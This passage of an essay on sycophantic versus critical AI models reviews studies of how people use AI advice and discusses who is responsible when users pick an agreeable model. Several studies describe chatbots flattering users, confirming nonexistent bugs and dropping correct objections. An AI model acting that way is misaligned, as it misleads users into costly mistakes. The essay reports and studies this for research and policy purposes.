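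People may not use good advice when they have it. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a language model helped doctors to diagnose. According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, 50 doctors had an hour to work through up to six written cases, either with the model and their usual resources or with the usual resources alone. The median score was 76% with the model and 74% without it, which was not a statistically significant difference. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors who didn't have it. Some doctors may have dismissed its correct suggestions, and others may have asked it narrower questions than the researchers did.

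Finally, people can respond to criticism by changing the wrong thing. In the email study, people wrote more after feedback from the objective version, but after adjusting for the first drafts, their final emails scored only 0.03 points higher than those written with the baseline on a scale from 0 to 5, with a plausible range of −0.13 to 0.18. The emails were short complaints about headphones and a noisy neighbour, so there may not have been much to improve.

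### Losing a wrong idea without finding the right one

Batista and Griffiths tested their theory of sycophancy with a game in which 557 people tried to guess the hidden rule behind the sequence 2-4-6. The rule was that all three numbers had to be even. In each of three rounds, people proposed a rule and rated from 0 to 100 how likely it was to be correct. Between rounds, an AI based on GPT-5.1 showed them another sequence.

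The versions of the AI differed in how they picked the sequence. If someone guessed "numbers that go up by two", the confirming version might show 8-10-12, which fits the guess, and the disconfirming version might show 2-8-14, which doesn't. Another version used a prepared list of random even numbers, regardless of the guess. The default version had no instructions about which sequences to pick.

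| How the AI picked sequences | Found the rule | Average change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| **Default** | 5.9% | +5.4 |
| **To fit the user's guess** | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| **To contradict the user's guess** | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| **At random from even numbers** | 29.5% | −56.8 |

The paper's most striking result is that people made nearly five times as many discoveries with unbiased examples as with the default. Those examples came from a random list that didn't depend on what people said, so this result doesn't show the effect of a critical model. The disconfirming version is a better stand-in for one, and its advantage was much smaller. It beat the default by 8.2 percentage points, which was significant only on a one-sided test, and its lead over the confirming version could easily have been due to chance.

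The random list probably did better because it tested more ideas at once. The sequence 2-8-14 rules out "numbers that go up by two", but it fits "numbers that go up in equal steps", so a user can replace one wrong rule with another. A random sequence like 18-4-10 rules out both. Similarly, a critical sibling that only disputes the baker's claim that her rent is fair might leave her with a new mistaken idea about rent. A random selection of local leases would show her typical rents and whether most of the leases had an exit clause.

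Contradiction did make people less sure of wrong answers. Among those who never found the rule, confidence fell by 15.8 points with the disconfirming version and rose by 10.5 points with the confirming one. This could matter outside a guessing game, since someone who has missed a flaw in a lease but feels less certain about it might ask somebody else.

A user might also stop asking a more critical model. About 16% of people given the random list never gave a final confidence rating, compared with 2% of those given the confirming version. Even if everyone who dropped out had failed, around a quarter of the random-list group would have found the rule, so dropout alone doesn't explain the result. But the difference in dropout suggests that some people leave a source that keeps contradicting them.

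### When a critical chatbot helped a lot

*Invisible Saboteurs* (Bo, Kazemitabaar et al., 2025) found a much larger benefit on a more realistic task. Twenty-four undergraduates who knew the basics of machine learning each tried to repair two programs, using a highly sycophantic chatbot for one and a less sycophantic chatbot for the other. The researchers had planted four mistakes in each program, such as letting a model grow so complex that it memorized its training data.

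The researchers measured how well the repaired programs classified new data. On average, students achieved 49% of the possible improvement with the less sycophantic chatbot and 5% with the sycophantic one. The 5% was statistically indistinguishable from no improvement. Results varied widely between students, but a gap this large was very unlikely to be due to chance.

Students brought a similar number of misconceptions to the sycophantic chatbot and to the other one, and relied on the two about equally. But they followed unhelpful advice for 47% of their work with the sycophantic chatbot, compared with 3% with the other. When one student asked about a problem that didn't exist, the sycophantic chatbot confirmed it and supplied irrelevant code. The student sent several more messages trying to make that code run, and said afterwards, "when I don't know, I just follow the chatbot".

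Another student doubted that one of the models was memorizing its training data, because it used only six pieces of information about each person. The less sycophantic chatbot told the student directly, and correctly, that this was wrong. The student ignored the correction, left the code unchanged and later gave the chatbot a low mark for reliability because it had insisted on the point. Someone who consults a more critical chatbot can therefore keep the same mistake and trust that chatbot less.

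The experiment's conditions were unusually favorable to the less sycophantic chatbot. A hidden helper model had access to the planted mistakes and identified the student's wrong ideas for both chatbots, so the less sycophantic one rarely had to find a mistake by itself. An ordinary critical model has no such help and will raise more false objections. The researchers also asked students to write down their theories before chatting, because in pilot tests the two chatbots behaved much alike when students asked open questions such as what was wrong with the code. If the baker uses the agreeable model, asking "What are the risks in this lease?" would probably work better than asking it to confirm that the lease is fine.

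Students took a quiz before and after each chat. Those using the less sycophantic chatbot became more confident in true statements about the program and less confident in false ones, but the number of statements they got right didn't differ detectably between the chatbots. In the guessing game, contradiction also changed people's confidence more than their answers. The policy discussions in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* showed a similar pattern. People changed their opinions in 36% of discussions with the objective version and 38% with the baseline, but their confidence fell in 14% of discussions with the objective version and 4% with the baseline. The difference in confidence became less certain once the researchers allowed for the number of tests they had run.

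### More moderate isn't always more correct

Political opinions can't be scored against a set of correct answers. Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, ran three experiments in which 3,285 people had short conversations with chatbots about subjects such as gun control, abortion and immigration. Some chatbots validated the participant's view and others challenged it. Sycophantic chatbots made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain, while disagreeable chatbots made them less so.

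Nobody can count these changes as errors gained or avoided, because a moderate view on gun control isn't necessarily more accurate. Cheng and colleagues' study of personal quarrels has the same problem. A sycophantic chat left people surer that they were right, but the researchers hadn't heard the other side. Rathje and colleagues' other main result was that sycophantic chatbots increased people's belief that they were better than average on qualities such as intelligence and empathy. This is closer to an error, because at most half of people can be above the median.

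The first two experiments also included a chatbot without special instructions, which had no effect on attitudes, according to Conlon and Schwardmann. If so, the shifts came from the chatbots at the two extremes, and switching between related models on a real menu might change a person's attitudes much less.

In the third experiment, as Hedrih describes, some of the chatbots gave facts about the topic, and others only validated or disagreed. One-sided facts accounted for most of the effect on attitudes, while validation accounted for how much people enjoyed the chat. The guessing game offers some support for this. A fifth version of its AI praised people's thinking enthusiastically but had no instructions on which sequences to show, and 11.8% of its users found the rule, no worse than with the default. Conlon and Schwardmann likewise found that the balance of arguments predicted people's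 decisions better than flattery did.

A critical sibling could therefore be kind to the baker and still be useful, as long as it mentions the exit clause. But kindness may not make her more likely to listen. Conlon and Schwardmann found no sign that supportive arguments made people more receptive to opposing ones. The analysis was only correlational, though, and their participants were forecasting earnings and dividing small sums, so they had little reason to take criticism personally.

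Even if the critical model would help the baker more, the agreeable one may still be better than no model, since an ordinary, somewhat sycophantic chatbot reduced those participants' errors.

### What doctors do with wrong advice

Some of the most carefully controlled evidence on how people handle an AI's mistakes comes from medical trials. In most of them, researchers choose which AI recommendations will be wrong and measure how much worse the doctors do. The trials don't compare critical models with agreeable ones, but the errors are similar. Wrongly clearing a patient resembles an agreeable model's approval of a flawed lease, and a false alarm resembles a critical model's false objection.

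In a 2025 trial described in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 doctors in Pakistan each diagnosed six written cases. All had completed a 20-hour course on AI that included how to evaluate its output. They could consult recommendations from GPT-4o, and about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. For half the doctors, the researchers had deliberately put errors into three of the six recommendations.

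Doctors who received error-free recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3% for doctors whose recommendations contained errors in three of the six cases. After adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. The first-choice diagnosis was correct 90.5% of the time in the error-free group and 76.1% in the other group. These averages include the three cases in which both groups received sound advice. If the errors did not affect performance on those cases, they lowered reasoning scores on the other three by about 28 points, twice the average difference.

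Every doctor in the trial had taken the course, so the trial can't show whether it helped, only that doctors who took it could still be misled by bad advice. Training may do more to help doctors benefit from good advice. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites recent work suggesting that language models help doctors more when the doctors are also trained in AI.

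Expertise in the subject itself seems to protect people better, though how much varies from study to study. Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026), in *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, asked 20 radiology residents to assess 15 invented breast imaging cases. Each case described the scan in words and gave an AI's estimate of the cancer risk, which was deliberately wrong in half the assessments. Ten residents were early in their training, and ten had completed a breast imaging rotation.

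*Augmentation or erosion?* reviews an earlier experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists rated 50 real mammograms on a standard scale of how suspicious they looked. The radiologists saw suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product, and 12 of the last 40 suggestions were wrong. The table shows how often the residents recommended the right next step and how often the radiologists chose the right rating.

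| | AI was right | AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Residents early in training** | 77.3% | 45.3% |
| **Residents with a breast imaging rotation** | 90.7% | 89.3% |
| **Inexperienced radiologists** | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| **Moderately experienced radiologists** | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| **Very experienced radiologists** | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The advanced residents were almost unaffected, while even the very experienced radiologists lost nearly half of their accuracy. One likely reason is that the residents read written findings, while the radiologists read real mammograms, which leave more room for doubt. If a written description plainly suggests cancer and the AI puts the risk at 10%, someone who knows the subject can see the contradiction. The advanced residents evidently saw it, because their median confidence in the AI's estimate fell from 5 out of 5 when it was right to 1 when it was wrong, compared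 with a fall from 4 to 3 among the early-stage residents. Dratsch and colleagues had also made the first ten suggestions correct to build the radiologists' trust in the system.

Experts can also catch many of a model's mistakes. In *A large language model for complex cardiology care*, general cardiologists judged that 6.5% of a medical model's responses contained clinically significant fabrications. The cardiologists caught most of them, and together with the model they made fewer errors overall.

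The baker, who knows little about leases, is closer to the early-stage residents. She can check the sums in a reply, but not what a termination clause means in law. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, notes that people defer to an AI more when its output is hard to verify. Experience with chatbots may also offer some protection. In the debugging experiment, sycophancy damaged the beliefs of heavy chatbot users much less, although with 24 students this is weak evidence. In Conlon and Schwardmann's much larger sample, people who used AI at least weekly moved further from their initial leanings after a chat than less frequent users.

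The Pakistani trial and the two breast imaging experiments had no group without AI, so they can't show whether wrong advice was worse than none. Two other studies allow that comparison. The review of medical education cites a simulation with 223 health professionals in which correct AI support made an accurate decision about ten times as likely (presumably in odds), but wrong support made people less accurate than they were without AI.

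Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, left GPT-4's own mistakes in place. They gave 101 American radiologists 20 real cases, either without AI or with one of three kinds of answer. The comparisons with the group that had no AI were:

| GPT-4's answer | GPT-4's first diagnosis was right | Radiologists' accuracy compared with no AI |
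|---|---|---|
| **One diagnosis, with little or no explanation** | 75% | +5.0 points (not significant) |
| **Five possible diagnoses, each with a short reason** | 65% | +2.5 points (not significant) |
| **Step-by-step reasoning to one diagnosis** | 80% | +12.2 points |

When the first diagnosis in the five-diagnosis answer was wrong, radiologists gave that same diagnosis 63% to 80% of the time. With the other two kinds of answer, they matched GPT-4's wrong diagnosis 25% to 31% of the time. These figures come from only a few cases, and some radiologists may have reached the wrong diagnosis without help. Still, the figures suggest that listing alternatives, as a careful critic would, doesn't necessarily make people more critical of a reply's main conclusion.

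Step-by-step reasoning did best, partly because GPT-4 was right more often when it answered that way. When the researchers kept only the cases where all three kinds of answer were right or all were wrong, step-by-step reasoning made no significant difference. It still had an advantage in another analysis that adjusted for GPT-4's correctness.

### When most objections are false

In the invented example, the critical sibling objects to 80% of flawed leases and 30% of sound ones. With 30 flawed leases in every 100, just over half of its objections are valid. Now suppose that only 5% of leases have a serious flaw. Among 1,000 leases, the same model raises 40 valid objections (80% of 50) and 285 false ones (30% of 950), so 88% of its objections are false. In general, if p is the share of plans with a flaw, h the rate of objections to flawed plans and a the rate of objections to sound ones, the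 share of objections that are valid is

ph / (ph + (1 − p)a).

For even half of the objections to be valid when p is 5%, the model could object to only about 4% of sound leases.

A model whose objections are mostly false can still be worth asking. If each valid objection saves a tenant $10,000 and each false one costs $100 in delay, the 40 valid objections save $400,000 and the 285 false ones cost $28,500. This assumes tenants act on every valid objection and lose only time on the false ones, but a tenant who drops a good shop because of a false objection loses far more than $100.

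Medical studies suggest that people act on false alarms. In the experiment with radiology residents, the AI sometimes gave a high cancer risk for a harmless finding. Early-stage residents recommended the right next step in 48% of those cases, compared with 76% when the estimate was correct. Their accuracy fell further, from 92% to 48%, when the AI gave too low a risk for a cancer. Each percentage is based on only 25 answers, so the difference in effect between the two kinds of mistake is uncertain. Advanced residents handled harmless findings equally well whether the AI was right or wrong.

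*Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in infectious disease medicine, cites two more examples. In one, software reading heart traces wrongly diagnosed atrial fibrillation, a type of irregular heartbeat. Clinicians accepted the diagnosis in a quarter of these cases, and 10% of the cases led to unnecessary drugs. In the other, erroneous warnings from electronic prescribing software increased prescribing errors overall.

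An anxious user may also prompt false objections. When users told the objective version in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* that they really disliked a piece of work, its feedback became more negative in 93% of the cases where it changed. If the baker writes that something about the lease feels wrong, even a model designed to be objective may give her reasons to think she is right. If her plan is sound, that pushback can be a form of sycophancy, because it agrees with her doubts.

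Users who see many false objections may stop reading them. In hospitals this is called alert fatigue. Doctors and pharmacists get so many unhelpful warnings, for example about drug interactions, that they start dismissing them by habit. A common measure is the override rate, the share of warnings that people dismiss, but a high rate doesn't by itself show that people have stopped paying attention. In the example with 1,000 leases, a tenant with perfect judgment would override the 88% of objections that are false. A tenant who dismissed 88% of all objections without reading them would have the same override rate but would miss about 35 of the 40 valid ones. To tell the two apart, researchers have to check whether the dismissed warnings were valid.

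Fatigue could cancel the critical model's advantage. In the original 100 leases, 24 of the critical model's 45 objections were valid, compared with six of the agreeable model's seven. The critical model therefore raised four times as many valid objections, but the two would prevent the same number of mistakes if tenants acted on its objections only a quarter as often. Tenants would have some reason to act on them less often, since a smaller share were valid.

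A chatbot may cause less fatigue than hospital software because most people consult it about a big decision only occasionally, and they can ask it to justify an objection. The cardiologists found that their model corrected its fabrications when they asked about them. But asking only helps if the model withdraws its wrong objections and keeps its correct ones, and a sycophantic model will tend to withdraw both.

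### Does choosing a critical model make people less careful?

If the baker picks a model described as critical and it flags no problems, she may take that as approval. In the example with 30 flawed leases in 100, the agreeable model flags no problems in 93 leases, of which 24 (26%) are flawed. The critical model flags no problems in 55, of which 6 (11%) are flawed. When the critical model flags no problems, that is evidence that a lease is sound, but about one in nine of these leases still has a serious flaw.

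The danger is that she relaxes too much. Suppose she would normally reread the lease herself and find half of the flaws that a model had missed, and that she corrects every flaw she hears about:

| | Flaws left if she rereads the lease | Flaws left if she doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| **Agreeable sibling** | 12 | 24 |
| **Critical sibling** | 3 | 6 |

Even if the baker stops rereading because she uses the critical model, she ends up with fewer flaws than if she had used the agreeable one and kept checking. But a property manager who would find more than three quarters of the remaining flaws herself would do better with the agreeable model and her own checking than with the critical model alone. And if a model sold as critical objects no more often than the agreeable one, and the baker stops rereading because she trusts the label, she is left with 24 flaws instead of 12.

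The experiments described so far offer only indirect evidence on whether people relax in this way. Researchers assigned people an AI, so the results don't isolate the effect of choosing an adviser or of seeing it labelled as critical.

Some people seem to assume they are right when a chatbot doesn't object. One student in the debugging experiment, who reported no longer talking to teaching assistants or professors, believed that "if I'm wrong, the [chatbot] should correct me". The same student got into a habit of following unhelpful advice from the sycophantic chatbot. Labelling a model as critical would give users better grounds for this expectation, but could also strengthen it. A tenant who has chosen a critical model could also feel relieved of responsibility, as some students in Skitka's flight simulator did.

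A blunt manner might also remove a useful warning sign. Several students in the debugging experiment said that an upbeat, agreeable tone made them suspect that a chatbot was making things up. One said that agreement "makes me take things with a grain of salt". If a flattering tone makes people more careful, they may be less careful with a model that sounds stern, even when it is wrong equally often. And if users normally discount an AI's support, as Conlon and Schwardmann suggest, a "critical" label would give them a reason to discount it less.

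Making AI use voluntary doesn't seem to be enough to keep people alert. The doctors in Pakistan were free to ignore GPT-4o's recommendations, but the planted errors still lowered their scores. They could choose whether to consult GPT-4o but couldn't choose between models, and no group was required to use it, so the trial doesn't show whether having a choice made them more or less careful.

Conlon and Schwardmann have some evidence on how people respond to advice they wanted. Before each decision, participants said whether they would like to discuss that task or a later one with an AI. The researchers nearly always ignored the answer and assigned the chat at random, so they could compare its effect on people who had asked for one and people who hadn't. If anything, those who had asked moved further away from their initial leaning. They should have moved further towards it if wanting advice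 made people less critical of a sycophantic adviser. This is mildly reassuring, although participants were choosing when to talk to an AI, not which AI to talk to.

People who choose the more critical model may already be unusually careful. If a company compared its customers and found that users of the critical model made fewer errors, it might wrongly credit the model for errors those users avoided by rereading their leases or calling a lawyer. The comparison could also understate the model's benefit if people mainly used it for their riskiest plans.

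Trust in the critical model may also carry over to the agreeable one, especially when a router switches between them under one product name. The debugging experiment suggests that the baker might not notice the switch. The 24 students used both chatbots within an hour and a half, yet 12 noticed no difference and 5 noticed only things like formatting or depth of explanation. Some who did notice a difference attributed it to how they had worded their questions. On average, students rated the two chatbots about equally helpful and reliable, although only one had helped them fix the program.

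## Does offering the choice make users responsible for errors?

Suppose the baker picks the agreeable sibling, which approves her lease. She signs, sales come in a third below forecast, and she can't get out of the lease. She could have switched to the critical sibling with one click, and it would probably have objected. Saying that she is responsible for the loss because she chose the model could mean that she caused it, that she could have prevented it, that she deserves blame for it, or that she should pay for it. She might be responsible in one of these senses and not in the others.

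### Four senses of responsibility

Whether her choice of model caused the loss depends on what would have happened if she had chosen the other one. In the invented example of 100 leases, the agreeable model missed 24 of the 30 flawed ones. If the critical model caught every flaw that the agreeable one did, it would have objected to 18 of those 24, or 75%. But only half of the valid objections led to a better lease, so the chance that the critical model would have prevented her loss is about 38%.

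In an ordinary American negligence case, the person suing has to show that the harm would more likely than not have been avoided. On these numbers, the critical sibling would probably have warned the baker, but she would probably have ended up with a flawed lease anyway. That weakens equally the company's argument that her choice caused the loss and her argument that the company caused it by offering her a model that missed the flaw. If she could show that she always acts on this kind of warning, the chance that the critical sibling would have prevented the loss would go back up to 75%.

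Being able to prevent a loss is different from causing it. The baker could easily have improved her chances by switching models, but she had no reason to switch if she didn't know that the models differed. The company couldn't have known in advance that her lease lacked an exit clause, but it could have made the more critical model the default for everyone who uploads a lease. The fact that one of them could have acted doesn't reduce what the other could have done.

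Blame depends on what people knew and why they acted. Imagine three bakers who lose the same amount after the same reply. The first never opened the model menu. The second picked the agreeable model to help her name her cakes and forgot to switch back. The third asked the critical model, read its objection about the exit clause, and then kept asking the agreeable one until it approved her plan. Only the third seems clearly to blame for how she used the models, although the second was a little careless. The company is also more to blame if its own tests had shown that the default model often approves bad plans.

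Finally, someone may owe compensation without deserving blame. Under strict liability, for example, a manufacturer must pay for injuries caused by a defective product even if it was careful. Similarly, the baker bears the cost of her rent unless someone else owes her the money, but this doesn't imply that anyone has judged her to be at fault.

Vallentyne (2010), in *Brute Luck and Responsibility*, likewise separates responsibility for an outcome from an obligation to compensate its victims. He also says philosophers have paid too little attention to partial responsibility. It matters here because the user's choice of a model may settle only part of the question of responsibility, though it is often meant to settle all of it.

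### Why the choice might count against the user

The simplest argument for holding users responsible is that adults are entitled to make their own decisions, including bad ones. If the baker wants encouragement rather than criticism, a company that overrides her is treating her like a child. And if she insists on that freedom, it seems unfair for her to hold the company responsible when her choice turns out badly.

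Users also have different needs. A tenant whose lawyer will read the lease gains much less from the critical model than the baker does, but still has to put up with its false objections. If companies had to pay whenever an agreeable model missed something, they might withdraw it from people who have good reasons to use it.

A third argument compares the choice to medical consent. Patients who agree to an operation after hearing about its risks can't usually sue just because one of those risks came about. A user who chose the agreeable sibling after reading that it misses four times as many opportunities to object might be in a similar position. But patients consent only to the risks described to them, and not to carelessness. The menu label "Friendly" describes a tone of voice. If the setting also makes the baker more likely to sign a bad lease, she can't learn that from the label.

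In his 1986 lectures, *The Significance of Choice*, the philosopher T. M. Scanlon examined why choice has this moral force. He argues that having a choice is valuable because it lets people shape what happens to them, and that its value depends on the conditions in which they choose. He rejects what he calls the forfeiture view, that someone who could have chosen otherwise gives up the right to complain about the result. In one of his examples, a town has to move hazardous waste, and officials fence off the route and warn everyone. A resident who climbs the fence out of curiosity has little to complain about, partly because he chose to climb, but also because the officials had already done enough to protect him.

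On Scanlon's view, then, we should consider how the options were presented as well as which one the user chose. A description that lets the baker predict which model will object is valuable to her, and she would have less to complain about if she ignored it. A list of version numbers gives her very little. *Harmful Choices* (2013), an article on Scanlon's account, examines whether policy should favour giving people choices even if they harm themselves and aren't fully in control of how they choose.

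### Who knows enough to choose well?

Legal scholars Guido Calabresi and Jon Hirschoff proposed in 1972 that liability for an accident should fall on whoever was best placed to weigh the costs of avoiding it and to act on that judgment. For sibling models, the user and the company each have only part of the information needed to do this.

Of the quantities in the rule for choosing a sibling, the baker knows roughly how much a flawed lease or a delay would cost her and how much she dislikes criticism. She doesn't know how much more often the critical sibling catches flaws, or how many extra false objections it raises. The company can measure both by testing the two models on the same thousand leases. Neither the baker nor the company knows how likely her lease is to have a flaw. The company might know how common such flaws are, and she may well be overconfident about hers.

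If the company published those rates in a form the baker could use, she would be better placed than the company. If it doesn't, she can't compare the models, however many it offers. So whether responsibility moves to the user depends more on what the company tells her than on whether it lets her choose. Even with the figures, the baker may wrongly believe that her lease is an exception, and it isn't obvious how much of that mistake the company should pay for.

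Trying the models may not give her the missing information either, since people often find an agreeable model just as objective as a critical one. Many users also keep the default, and someone who left a setting alone has done much less to accept a risk than someone who turned it on.

The argument from autonomy is weakest when somebody else bears the loss. If a hospital picks an agreeable model and a patient suffers from a wrong diagnosis, the patient never agreed to that risk. The same is true of the baker's two employees if the shop closes. Her choice might excuse the company for her own loss, but it is hard to see how it could do so for theirs.

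### The moral crumple zone

Elish (2019) argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* that when a complex automated system fails, the blame may fall on a person who had only limited control over it. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Similarly, blaming the person protects the system's reputation "at the expense of the nearest human operator". Elish says this can happen by accident or by design.

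One of Elish's cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots reacted wrongly to a situation they didn't understand. Much of the coverage focused on their mistakes. Elish draws attention to the system around them, including automation that had left pilots with little practice at flying by hand and then returned control to them when the sensors failed.

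A chatbot user is easy to blame in the same way. She typed the question, read the reply and signed the lease, whereas the company made the model agreeable through decisions taken months earlier. A menu could make this worse by adding another decision she can be blamed for. The company could then point to her choice even if the menu gave her no useful control.

But the baker had more time than the pilots. The crew of Flight 447 had to react within minutes, while she had until Friday and could have asked a second model or a friend. If she knew what the models were like and had time to switch, she had real control, and calling her a crumple zone would excuse too much. Elish's idea is most useful for checking whether an operator had real control, and it doesn't mean that operators are always innocent.

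### Does the idea of choice make people blame victims?

Some experimental evidence suggests that a menu could lead people to blame users more, even if it gives users no more control. *The Unanticipated Interpersonal and Societal Consequences of Choice* (Savani, Stephens and Markus, 2011) reported five studies of what happens when people have the idea of choice in mind. In two of them, thinking about choice made participants blame victims more and feel less empathy for disadvantaged people.

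*The Paradoxical Consequences of Choice* (Madan et al., 2020), a review of this research, describes one of the methods. Participants watched a video of a man spending an evening at home. Some pressed a button whenever he made a choice, and others whenever he touched an object. Those who looked for choices were then more inclined to see other people as responsible for their own situations, even though the researchers hadn't given the victims any more options.

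In *Choice and Personal Responsibility*, Cappelen, Fest and colleagues (2022) studied a situation closer to choosing from a menu. They asked outsiders to divide money between two workers with unequal earnings. In some cases, the inequality was due to luck alone. In others, the workers had made either a "nominal" choice, which had no real influence on the result, or a "forced" choice, which had no reasonable alternative. The outsiders accepted more inequality after either kind of choice than after luck alone.

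A nominal choice in this kind of experiment can be as trivial as picking whether a green or a blue ball stands for the larger sum. Choosing between two models with uninformative names isn't much more meaningful, since the baker can't tell which one is more likely to save her money. The experiment suggests that people might hold her to that choice anyway. Her choice would be forced if the more critical model were available only on a plan she couldn't afford, but outsiders might still tell her that she had picked the free one.

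These studies measured small changes in attitudes or divisions of small sums, and none involved AI. The effect may also depend on culture, since Savani and colleagues found that thinking about choice didn't reduce empathy among Indian participants. The research shows that the feeling that "she picked it" is a poor guide to blame, because people have much the same feeling when the choice was meaningless. Blaming the chooser can still be fair, because people do sometimes choose badly.

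Researchers could easily test this directly by describing the baker's loss to several groups of people and changing only the menu. She would have no choice of model in one version, choose between two unexplained names in another, and choose between two models with published rates of missed flaws in a third. If people blamed her as much for the unexplained choice as for the informed one, companies could escape blame by adding a menu that doesn't help users choose.

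### Optional safety equipment

American courts have dealt with a similar question about machines. They have had to decide whether a manufacturer is liable when a buyer declines an optional safety device and somebody is hurt in an accident that the device might have prevented. New York has an unusually clear test for this.

The test comes from *Scarangella v. Thomas Built Buses* (1999). A school bus driver was injured when a colleague reversed a bus into her in their employer's yard. The seller had offered an alarm that sounds when a bus reverses, but the employer had turned it down because the alarms were noisy and the yard was in a residential area, and had told its drivers to use their horns instead. The injured driver sued the manufacturer, arguing that a bus without the alarm was defective, but New York's highest court, the Court of Appeals, disagreed.

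Chief Judge DiFiore, in *Fasolas v. Bobcat of New York, Inc.* (2019), restates the conditions under which a product isn't defective for lack of an optional safety device:

- The buyer is "thoroughly knowledgeable" about the product and its use, and actually knows that the device is available.
- There are normal circumstances of use in which the product isn't unreasonably dangerous without the device.
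- The buyer is in a position to weigh the benefits and risks of going without it, for the particular use that the buyer has in mind.

If all of these conditions hold, the buyer is better placed than the manufacturer to decide, and a well-considered decision to go without the device excuses the manufacturer. The manufacturer has to show that the conditions hold. The New York Appellate Division stressed this in *Beemer v Deere & Co* (2005) when it rejected a manufacturer's attempt to do so.

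#### Knowledge of the product

The baker would almost certainly fail the knowledge condition. She may have seen a second model on the menu, but she doesn't know how the two differ, and she doesn't know either one thoroughly. A hospital could meet the condition by running both models on old cases, asking the company for error rates and having its own specialists compare the results.

Even a business can be less well informed than it looks, as *Fasolas* shows. Elias Fasolas rented a small loader for two days to clear his family's land, and died when a tree came through the open front of the cab. The manufacturer, Bobcat, sold an optional door for $800 to $1,000. Bobcat said its distributor had told the rental company about the door by going through a checklist on delivery. Judge Jenny Rivera pointed out in her dissent that the checklist had 20 items and didn't mention the door by name, and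 that the rental company's employees testified that they learned about the door only after the accident. A line about "improved candour" in a model's release notes could be about as informative as that checklist.

#### Normal circumstances of use

The condition about normal use is easier to satisfy for a general chatbot. People use agreeable models to name cakes and draft invitations, tasks that don't require a more critical model. Read literally, the condition may require only one such use.

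But judges have disagreed about this reading. In *Passante v Agway Consumer Prods., Inc.* (2009), a worker fell from a hinged ramp between a loading dock and a truck when the truck drove off. His employer had declined a device that locks trucks to the dock. Judge Pigott, writing for the majority, held that the defendants hadn't shown that the ramp would normally be used in circumstances where it was safe enough without the lock. Judge Smith argued in dissent that the majority had misstated the test, which is only whether such circumstances exist, and that if they do, buyers should decide for themselves whether they need the device. Ten years later, in *Fasolas*, Rivera quoted Smith's version of the test but attributed it to the court.

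The difference between the readings matters for a hospital. If it uses the agreeable model to tidy up appointment letters, the model passes under both. If it bought the model to check diagnoses, an error missed in normal use can kill someone. Under Pigott's reading, the manufacturer might then lose its defence even though the hospital knew what it was buying. For a consumer, a court would have to decide whether asking about leases and medicines is a normal use of a chatbot. In Anthropic's sample, about 6% of users were asking for guidance on their own lives, which is a very large number of people.

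Pigott's main evidence was a sales brochure from the manufacturer of the ramp. To promote its truck locks, the company vividly described how workers fall when a trailer moves away, and called the gap at the dock the "Danger Zone". The brochure helped to show that the ramp was dangerous without a lock. An AI company could create the same kind of evidence against itself if it advertised its critical sibling by describing how an agreeable one had led people into ruinous leases. That gives companies a reason to be vague about how their siblings differ, when users need clear descriptions. But being vague also makes it harder for a company to show that its customers were knowledgeable.

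#### The ability to weigh the risks

The baker knows her finances much better than the company does, but she can't do the comparison without the models' error rates. Someone who had read those rates and understood leases might pass the test. A hospital is in a stronger position because it can measure the rates on its own cases and decide how to use the model. In *Scarangella*, the bus company could similarly weigh the noise against the risk, train its drivers and make rules for the yard.

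*Fasolas* was mainly about this condition. A jury had awarded $1 million and assigned half the fault to the rental company, a quarter to each of two Bobcat businesses and none to Fasolas. A lower appeals court had upheld the verdict, reasoning that a rental company can't control what its customers do and so can't weigh the risks for them. The Court of Appeals reversed and ordered a new trial against Bobcat. It held that a buyer's control over how people use the product is relevant but not decisive, since a rental company may know its customers and can refuse to rent to some of them. The court didn't decide whether Bobcat met the three conditions.

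Rivera objected that the person who rents the machine needs the information, not the business that owns it. She described a weekend gardener who gets a five-minute explanation and is then expected to weigh risks like a professional. Suppose a start-up builds a lease-checking app on the more agreeable model to save money, and the baker uses it without being offered a choice of models. The baker is then in Fasolas's position, and the start-up is in the rental company's. Under the majority's approach, the start-up's informed decision might protect the AI company from the baker's claim. The start-up itself could still be liable, as the rental company was.

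New York courts were still applying the three-condition test in 2021. On balance, the test would rarely excuse a company when a consumer chose the model, but would do so more often when a hospital did.

#### Where the comparison breaks down

In American law, product liability mostly covers physical injuries and property damage, so the baker couldn't use it to recover money lost on a lease. Courts also haven't settled whether a chatbot's reply counts as a product. In 2025, a federal judge in Florida allowed product claims to proceed in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a case about a teenager's death, where they concerned defects in a chatbot app rather than the ideas it expressed. An overly agreeable reply could be described as either a defect in the app or an idea it expressed.

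The two cases also differ in practical ways. Anyone standing behind a bus can hear whether it has a reversing alarm, but the siblings differ only in how often they object, so the baker can learn very little from one reply. The bus company also made its decision once, about a vehicle that stayed the same. Chatbots can change quickly, as ChatGPT's default did in early 2026, so a careful choice made in January could be out of date by March.

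The bus without an alarm only failed to give a warning, but an agreeable model may also make the baker more confident in her mistake. The model is more like a bus that sounds an all-clear without a sensor to check the road. This weakens the argument that the buyer merely declined extra protection, because the basic product may add to the danger.

The alarm cost money and had to be fitted, but users can often switch to a sibling model for free in the middle of a conversation. This difference favours the AI company, because it is more reasonable to expect users to switch, provided that they know when it would help.

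### The position in the European Union

The European Union's AI Act puts duties on providers, which develop AI systems, and on deployers, which use them professionally. Its most relevant rules aren't in force yet and will apply only to systems the law classes as high-risk.

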